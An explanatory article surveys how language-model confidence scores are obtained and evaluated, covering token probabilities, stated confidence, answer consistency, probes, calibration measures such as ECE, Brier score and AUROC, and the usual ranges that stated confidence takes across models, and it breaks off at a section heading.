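# How reliable are AI models' confidence scores, and what does unusual confidence on easy or hard tasks mean?

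## What is a model's confidence score?

A large language model will answer almost any question, and it writes right and wrong answers in much the same fluent prose. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that a user or developer takes as the model's probability that its answer is right. Developers use these scores to decide which answers to show, which to pass to a person or a stronger model, and which to withhold.

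Researchers get a model's confidence score from one of four sources: the probabilities the model assigns to words as it generates them, a figure the model writes when asked, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, or the output of a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Each measures something different, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

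### From raw scores to probabilities

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(token i) = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j

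Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, the reply so far reads "It's", and only three possible next tokens have scores high enough to matter: Canberra with 3, Sydney with 2 and Melbourne with 0. (All figures in this running example are invented.) Raising e to each score gives 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each result by their total, 28.5, gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

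A setting called temperature divides the raw scores before softmax. At temperature 2, Canberra's probability drops from 0.705 to 0.55, even though the model and the question are the same.

### Token probability

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "It's" has a probability of 0.30 as an opening, "It's Canberra" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.705, or about 0.21. The product shrinks as replies get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean per token instead, which here is 0.46. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues noted in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

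The figure of 0.46 is low more because the model could have opened with "Canberra" or "The capital" instead of "It's" than because it was undecided between Canberra and Sydney. Those other openings take probability away from "It's". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability. A token probability is therefore the probability of a wording, given the text before it.

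The probability a model assigns to an answer depends heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, even though the answers and their correctness were unchanged.

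Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because each answer has one spelling. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), for instance, ends the prompt with a phrase such as "Final answer:" and applies softmax over the option letters alone. This method fails when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of its first token then has no direct bearing on the final answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states this limit for its own scores.

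Another approach is to use the probability of a token that represents the claim. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, the model first proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true. The paper calls the probability of the token "True" P(True). This probability is about whether the answer is true, though it may still be inaccurate.

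A model computes token probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation. But users can see them only if the provider returns them, and for many of the strongest models the provider doesn't. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main commercial models return. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never had it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a request for token probabilities from Astra, a newer frontier model, returned an error.

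### Stated confidence

A prompt can also ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. The model then writes, say, "Canberra, 95%". Papers often call this verbalized confidence. It works with any model that outputs text and uses a few extra tokens.

A model's stated confidence, such as "95%", is meant to be the probability that its answer is right, but the model generates it by the same process as any other text, and nothing in that process forces the figure to match how often the model is right. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google, mostly on trivia questions. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) explained 38% when the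 researchers read them at the line break just after the answer. When the researchers copied these activations from answers with low stated confidence into cases with high stated confidence, the stated figure fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. In this model, at least, stated confidence draws on some evaluation of the answer that goes beyond token probability.

A model's stated confidence can also change with the format of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, and again using five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was 0.126, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. A third format let the models answer or pass, with one point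 for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Under those rules, answering gives a better expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. But the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

### Answer consistency

A confidence score can also come from asking the model the same question several times. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines this score as the share of samples that give the most frequent answer. If ten samples at a temperature above zero give Canberra seven times and Sydney three times, the score is 0.7.

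A variant rewords the question each time. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took a competition mathematics problem that the model Qwen3-8B had solved and gave it to the model in seven equivalent forms, including a dialogue, a table of options and a Chinese translation. The model chose the right option twice, chose the same wrong option three times and gave no readable answer twice. Only 4 of the 21 possible pairs of answers matched, a consistency of 0.19.

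Counting is easy when answers are letters or numbers. With free text somebody has to decide which answers are the same, and semantic entropy is the best-known method for doing so. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers go together if each one implies the other in the context of the question, a judgement the researchers leave to a second, smaller language model.
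3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the groups, that is, minus the sum of p × ln p. Entropy is 0 when one meaning has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If these are treated as three separate answers, their entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping them by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Because high entropy means low confidence and entropy can exceed 1, semantic entropy has to be converted before it can serve as a confidence score in the strict sense.

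Consistency methods need only the model's text. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the share of sampled answers in each meaning group can replace the token probabilities with little loss. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 79% of the time, against 69% for entropy over wordings. The method requires extra computation because they sampled ten answers per question, which can require up to 45 comparisons of meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) treats this extra computation as the method's main weakness, though Kuhn and colleagues argue that the comparisons take little computation relative to generating the answers.

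Consistency estimates the probability that the model will give the same answer again. Repeating a question can therefore expose arbitrary errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Repetition does not expose an error that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 members of a graduate computing course drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time.

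### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes a model's activations and outputs a probability. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations and whether each answer was right, and fit the probe's weights to predict which answers were right. For the Australian question, a probe might output 0.85, which roughly means that the model correctly answered 85% of the training questions with similar activations.

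Building a probe requires a labelled set of questions and access to the model's internals, so outsiders can build one only for open models. Once built, probes are fast, and some read the activations before the model has written a word. *No Answer Needed* (2025) recommends them over sampling when time or tokens are limited. Probes can also pick up information that the model's text leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, probes separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well on questions where stated confidence did hardly better than chance.

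A probe estimates the probability of whatever it was trained to predict, which may not be correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses semantic entropy as the training target, so those probes also miss errors that the model repeats. Training on correctness does not fully solve this problem. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models together with a probe to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The scores tracked accuracy on topics close to the training questions, but on more distant topics they tracked consistency instead and were high for many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong option.

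### How the four can disagree

The reply "It's Canberra" now has four scores, which differ because they measure different things, not because any of them is mistaken. The token score, 0.46, is the probability of that exact wording. The stated score, 0.95, is the confidence the model reported in writing. The repetition score, 0.70, is how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. The probe's score, 0.85, is based on how often answers with similar activations were correct.

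The scores can also agree and all be misleading. If a model has a firm misconception and answers Sydney ten times out of ten, its consistency would be 1, and its token probability and stated confidence would probably be high. Only the probe would have much chance of giving a low score, provided its training questions included similar mistakes.

Measurements also show that different confidence scores can be only loosely related. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.086 between stated confidence and the other two scores they tested, a probe and answer consistency, while those two agreed moderately with each other in most settings. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined how confidence changes over a conversation. On 172 of 200 trivia questions from one test condition, the token probability of Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose but its stated confidence did not. A decline in stated confidence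 was specific to that model, however, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose. Saying that a model "was 90% confident" is therefore incomplete without specifying which score was used.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score, whatever its source, can be good or bad in two separate ways, called calibration and discrimination. For example, a weather forecaster might predict each evening whether it will rain the next day and give the chance that her prediction is right. She has good calibration if those chances match her record, so that 80% of the predictions she gives an 80% chance come true. She has good discrimination if she gives higher chances to her right predictions than to her wrong ones, even if the chances don't match her record.

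A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or good discrimination without good calibration. Suppose she is right on 75% of days. If she gives every prediction 75% confidence, her calibration is perfect, but nobody can tell from her scores which days to doubt. If she instead gives 60% to every prediction that comes true and 55% to every one that fails, her discrimination is perfect but her calibration is poor.

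Overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds the share of right answers, as when a forecaster averages 90% confidence but is right 75% of the time. Underconfidence is the reverse, as with the forecaster who gave confidences of 60% and 55%.

Language models show the same split. Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence scores on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. After calibration, stated confidence had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy (the next section gives the formula), largely because it stayed close to that 28%, like a forecaster who repeats the long-run average. Answer consistency had about twice the gap but was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more when deciding which answers a person should check.

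### Confidence and difficulty

A confidence score applies to one model's answer, whereas a task's difficulty depends on which group is trying to solve it. Bao and colleagues measure difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that gets the task wrong, so this "population difficulty" changes with the group. Lin and colleagues observed that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on arithmetic problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so the difficulty of these tasks for humans would have been a poor guide to their difficulty for GPT-3.

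A task that most models fail tends to leave any one of them unsure, but a model can still be confident on a hard task. The mathematics problem that Qwen3-8B solved, and then mostly missed when the wording changed, had a population difficulty of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the reference group failed it. If the model had given the same right answer all seven times, its confidence by that measure would have been 1.

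A confidence anomaly is a score far from what the same model usually gives, using the same method, on tasks of the same difficulty. For example, if a model states 95% confidence for nearly everything, 95% on a very hard problem is not an anomaly, but 55% on the capital of Australia would be, even if the model correctly answered Canberra.

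## How is the reliability of confidence measured?

The standard measures need a confidence score for each answer and a mark of 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already provide both. Yet they found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

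The measures are easiest to understand when applied to real forecasts. One recent mathematics study includes few enough forecasts that the measures can be recomputed by hand. Its confidence scores did very badly on some measures and fairly well on another.

### A hundred open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for open problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions. Half were to be little known and half somewhat known. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies differential equations to the study of curved shapes, and gave each a probability of success, ranging from 50% to 99%. It then tried until September 1 to prove or disprove them, using web search, computation and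 parallel copies of itself. The researchers backed every solution they counted with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, though some of these proofs take geometric facts as given because Lean's library lacks them.

The analysis excludes 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model stated its probabilities, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. The other two were written without a necessary condition, and the model's answers relied on that omission, so they solved the problems as worded but not the ones mathematicians care about. On the remaining 87 problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

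### Mean overconfidence

The simplest measure subtracts accuracy from average confidence. If p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 or 0 depending on whether the answer was right, then:

mean overconfidence = average of (p − y) = mean confidence − accuracy

The 87 stated probabilities add up to 53.67, which is the number of problems the model should have solved if its figures had been accurate. It solved 9, so its mean overconfidence was (53.67 − 9) / 87, or 0.513. A negative result would have meant underconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the same formula under the name "calibration gap".

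This measure can understate a model's errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated 53.1% on average, only 1.4 percentage points below the true chance of 54.5% calculated from life tables. But some of its figures were too high and others too low, and the typical gap was 4 points under a measure in which these errors don't cancel.

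### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

That measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups, called bins, by their confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then it averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

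Khaitan and colleagues used five bins for the conjectures:

| Stated confidence | Problems | Mean confidence | Share solved | Gap | Gap × problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

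The last column adds up to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. This equals the mean overconfidence only because the model was overconfident in every bin, so no underconfident bins offset the others in the mean.

A reliability diagram plots the same table. Each bin is a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For the conjectures, all five points lie far below the diagonal, but the first four rise from left to right. The model solved about 5% of the problems where its confidence was in the fifties and 38% of those where it was in the eighties.

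The fifth point, at zero, represents a single problem. The model gave itself a 90% chance of solving it and reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities, which it could not prove. Khaitan and colleagues found that high confidence often reflected a plausible way to simplify a problem, but the simplified problem was also hard.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

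Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. ChatGPT scored 0.351 on the conjectures. It would have scored 0.25, which is better, by stating 50% for every problem, because the difference between confidence and outcome would always be 0.5, which is then squared. ChatGPT never stated a confidence below 50%, so each failure scored at least 0.25, and 78 of the 87 attempts failed. Failures averaged about 0.38 and successes about 0.10.

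The Brier score has a useful property: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose the true chance of success is q and the model states p. Its expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a forecast above or below q makes the expected score worse. The second term doesn't depend on p. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it reaches 0.25 for a coin toss even if the forecast is perfect. A Brier score of 0.15 can therefore be excellent on one test and poor on another.

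The Brier score for a whole set of forecasts splits in the same way. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, describes it as the sum of squared calibration error and "refinement", which measures how mixed the outcomes are among answers with the same confidence. For the five bins above, these are about 0.267 and 0.083, so roughly three quarters of ChatGPT's bad score came from calibration error, which a simple correction could in principle have repaired.

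### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the definition needs no curve:

AUROC = probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. ChatGPT solved nine problems and failed 78, which makes 702 pairs of one solved and one failed problem. Its AUROC was 0.714, so the solved problem had the higher stated probability in about 71% of these pairs, with ties counted as half.

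Only the order of the scores matters for AUROC. If ChatGPT had stated 50 percentage points less for every problem, its AUROC would have been the same and its other results far better. The table compares its actual forecasts with that correction and with two constant forecasts, all for the same 87 problems and the same outcomes:

| Forecast | Mean overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
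| As stated | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.714 |
| 50% for every problem | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 10.3% for every problem | 0 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.5 |
| As stated, minus 50 points | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.714 |

The last two rows require hindsight, since nobody knew the success rate in advance. But they show that confidence scores can be badly wrong as probabilities and still be informative. The corrected forecast has a slightly better Brier score than a constant forecast of 10.3% because it keeps the model's ranking of the problems.

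That ranking could have been useful in practice. The model solved four of the 17 problems (23.5%) with a stated chance of 75% or more, and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose those with the highest scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it doesn't show whether confidence scores match how often the model is right. Whether they are right depends on the decision. Choosing among problems requires only a ranking, but deciding whether any of them is worth a week of computing requires a realistic probability, and 61.7% would have been very misleading.

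### How much the conjecture study can support

The overconfidence on this list of problems is beyond reasonable doubt, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below 61.7%.

The evidence that the scores rank problems usefully is much weaker. It rests on nine successes, five of which came from two lines of argument, one settling two related problems and the other settling three. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links by resampling related problems together. They did this for the 92 problems that were open when the model stated its probabilities, including five they had excluded from the main analysis. The 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from random scores. AUROC was 0.730 among the lesser-known problems and 0.167 among the better-known ones, but the second figure means very little because it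 is based on only one success.

The researchers also don't report how much effort the model put into each problem. If it worked longest on the problems it was most confident of solving, the extra work would have helped it solve them, making its confidence ranking look more accurate than it was.

The study is also limited because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so there is no evidence on what its lower probabilities mean. This selection also tends to exaggerate overconfidence, because if a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problems it rates highly will include more of the overestimates. The study covers only one model in one field of mathematics, so the success rate it found shouldn't be used as a general rule for adjusting down the confidence of any model that claims to be 62% sure.

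### What calibration error misses

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher groups confidence scores into bins. The choice of bins matters most for stated confidence, because models tend to use a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and most of the model's confidence scores were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Changing the number of bins between 10 and 20 shifted the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because a small change in a bin's boundary can move many answers into another bin.

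The number of bins can also affect which method seems better. When Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a probe, stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE with 15 bins (0.037 against 0.050), but the two were almost equal with 10 bins (0.033 and 0.034). Large differences are less likely to depend on the number of bins. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), two models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English regardless of the number of bins. Llama 3's ECE in those languages stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for anything from 10 to 25 bins.

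Small bins also give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE above zero. If a bin holds 50 of the model's answers, all at 50% confidence, the share that are right will differ from 50% by nearly 6 percentage points on average, by chance alone. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance errors don't cancel across bins.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the problems with bins. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) puts roughly the same number of answers in each bin, so that none is nearly empty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Michael and colleagues keep a separate bin for answers at exactly 100%, so that claims of certainty don't mix with claims of 92%. *ConfidenceBench* adds a version that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. These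 methods are all sensible, but they give different numbers, so two ECEs are comparable only if they were calculated with the same method.

The second weakness is that a useless forecast can have a perfect ECE, whatever bins are chosen. The constant 10.3% in the table above is one example, like the forecaster who gives every prediction 75%. A model that is usually right and always states high confidence can also get a low ECE by accident, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of deceptively low values for this reason.

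Ghosh and colleagues measured a milder case, in which the models' stated confidence stayed close to their overall accuracy. Stated confidence had a low ECE but the worst Brier score of the three methods, 0.171, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for answer consistency.

ECE also groups answers only by confidence, so opposite errors within a group can cancel out. Answers given with 80% confidence might be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. If two thirds of them are on easy questions, 80% are right overall, and the group looks perfectly calibrated. Finding such errors requires splitting the results by difficulty.

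The Brier score is only a partial remedy, because a model with no ability at the task can still score well. If nearly all of its answers are wrong, uniformly low confidence gives it a good Brier score. *Beyond the Final Layer* therefore advises against interpreting calibration measures where accuracy is no better than guessing. Every measure here also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, so evaluators need a rule for marking an essay or long report, which may be partly right, as one or the other.

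### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures for frontier models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, ask each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model compares the answer with the reference solution. They then report accuracy together with a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, a relative of ECE that squares the gaps:

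RMS calibration error = square root of the sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × (accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin)²

The RMS error squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. If half of a model's answers have no gap and half have a gap of 0.4, the ECE is 0.20 and the RMS error is 0.28. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE. For the conjectures, where most of the gaps were similar, the RMS error would be 0.517, compared with an ECE of 0.513.

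The usual procedure sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into groups of a fixed size. Researchers also choose this size. *AugMix* used groups of 100, *AssertBench* (2025) used 50, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, used 40.

When the exam came out in early 2025, every model had low accuracy and a high calibration error. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, and o3-mini had 13.4% and 80%. Newer models have much lower calibration errors, partly because they answer more questions correctly. A model that always stated 95% confidence would have a calibration error of about 92% if it got 2.7% of the questions right, and about 49% if it got 46.5% right.

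A fair comparison of calibration needs models of similar accuracy. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists one model with 46.50% accuracy and a 20% calibration error, and another with 46.44% accuracy and a 51% calibration error. The two are almost equally accurate, but the first model's stated confidence is a far better guide to how often it is right.

The result also depends on how the organisers chose the questions. They rejected any that leading models of the time could answer, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy is partly by design. A test built from a model's failures will make that model look overconfident even if its confidence is sound in general, just as a good weather forecaster would look overconfident if judged only on the days she got wrong. The effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used to select the questions. Faulty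 questions also inflate the error. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired them, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45% to 36%.

Phan and colleagues describe a high calibration error together with low accuracy as a sign of hallucination, meaning that the model presents plausible falsehoods as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accept a loose connection but give two counterexamples to treating the error as a measure of hallucination:

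- A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, although all its answers are false.
- A model that answers every question correctly and also states 0% each time has a calibration error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

Real models on this exam resemble neither case. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, so it must have given many wrong answers with high confidence, and in its case calibration error is loosely connected to hallucination. But a calibration error of 51% doesn't mean that a model made up 51% of its answers. Measuring hallucination requires counting the false answers a model gives when it could have said it didn't know, and the exam's scoring gives no credit for saying so.

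## What values do confidence scores usually take?

The confidence that models state is usually a high, round number. In most studies, most of a model's scores fall on a few values between 80% and 100%, and the rest of the scale is almost unused. Some models from 2026 don't follow this pattern, and scores based on token probability or answer consistency are distributed differently.

### High, round numbers

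Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were correct. Mean confidence ranged from 50% to almost 100% across the 66 combinations of model and question set, and only 12 of the 66 means were within three points of 88%.

Older models' scores also bunched near the top. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested models including GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and found that they stated their confidence in multiples of 5, mostly between 80% and 100%, much as people do.

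Small models' scores bunch most heavily near the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asking only for an answer followed by a percentage from 0 to 100. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Two models never went below 50% in more than 500 answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, also by Cacioli, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, though only 57.2% of its answers were right. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues studied gave scores of 90 or more in 87% of cases (13,121 of 15,000).

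Larger models use more of the scale, but not much more. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, a paper also titled *Rescaling confidence*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions:

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers at that value | Share at the three most common values | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
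| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 |

The accuracy figures in this paper look too low. It reports only 78% accuracy for GPT-5.2 on a set of grade-school math problems, which is hard to believe for such a strong model. Grading errors would not change how often each confidence value appears, so the table is more reliable than the paper's calibration results.

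If roundness made no difference, about a fifth of a model's scores would be multiples of 5, because 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are. For GPT-5.2, the share was 94.2%. Michael and colleagues compared chat models with reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. When the task was to guess a person's age at death, 91.4% of the chat models' scores were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of the reasoning models' scores. The reasoning models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a multiple of 5% in 18.0% of cases, about the share expected by chance, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 98.8%.

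The same model can also round its scores differently from one test to another. On another question set, where the prompt supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were multiples of 5%.

### Differences among recent models

The clearest evidence on newer models comes from a test of satellite image analysis. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, gave twelve models decades of raw satellite data and asked how the land at particular sites had changed. The models could write and run code, and they submitted each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The table shows how eight of the models distributed their scores:

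| Model | Below 0.7 | From 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 66.1% | 33.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.4% | 60.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44.3% | 50.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 23.3% | 67.0% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6% | 49.0% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9% | 44.7% | 52.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 41.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1% | 10.8% | 89.1% |

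More capable models don't necessarily give higher confidence scores. Opus 5.5 had the best results of all twelve models but almost never gave a score of 0.9 or more. When it gave a score below 0.7, its answer was still right 79% of the time, nearly as often as when Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.9 or more (85%).

The table leaves out cases where a model declined to answer for lack of evidence. On questions about what was on the ground, GPT-6.1 Sol declined in 30% of its attempts, Opus 5.5 in 4%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-6.1 Sol may therefore have skipped questions on which it would have stated low confidence, but skipped questions can't explain the contrast between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

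Scores were much higher in a smaller study, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of 90% or above, with a mean of 98.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 97 of its 123 answers at 90% or above, 20 in the eighties, and six lower.

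In both studies, the Anthropic models were less confident than the OpenAI models. But Fable 5 gave a confidence score of at least 90% for 79% of its answers about documents, while Opus 5.5 gave a score of at least 0.9 for 1.9% of its answers about satellite images. The models, tasks and scales all differed, so the two studies can't show which difference mattered most.

### Token probability and answer consistency

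Token probabilities are almost never round numbers. Michael and colleagues could compare them with stated confidence for three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. Fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were multiples of 5%, and they tended to be higher than the stated confidence.

The second result needs careful interpretation because the models reasoned in writing before choosing an option. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has named option C in its reasoning, it is almost certain to give the letter C as its answer, however doubtful that reasoning was.

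On questions with free-form answers, the order reverses. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni et al., 2024) found that confidence based on token probabilities was consistently much lower than stated confidence. One likely reason is that a free-form answer can be worded in many ways, and the probability is split among them.

Long replies score even lower unless researchers average the probability per token. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token reply has a probability of 0.36 and a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.006, but neither value indicates unusual doubt.

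Answer consistency can cluster at the extremes. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. It was right all ten times on 48.2% of the questions, wrong all ten times on 36.5%, and right on some attempts but not others on about 15%. Its consistency was therefore 1 on at least 48.2% of the questions. The share of right answers doesn't fully determine consistency on the rest, since ten wrong answers may be the same or all different.

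### How the prompt moves the range

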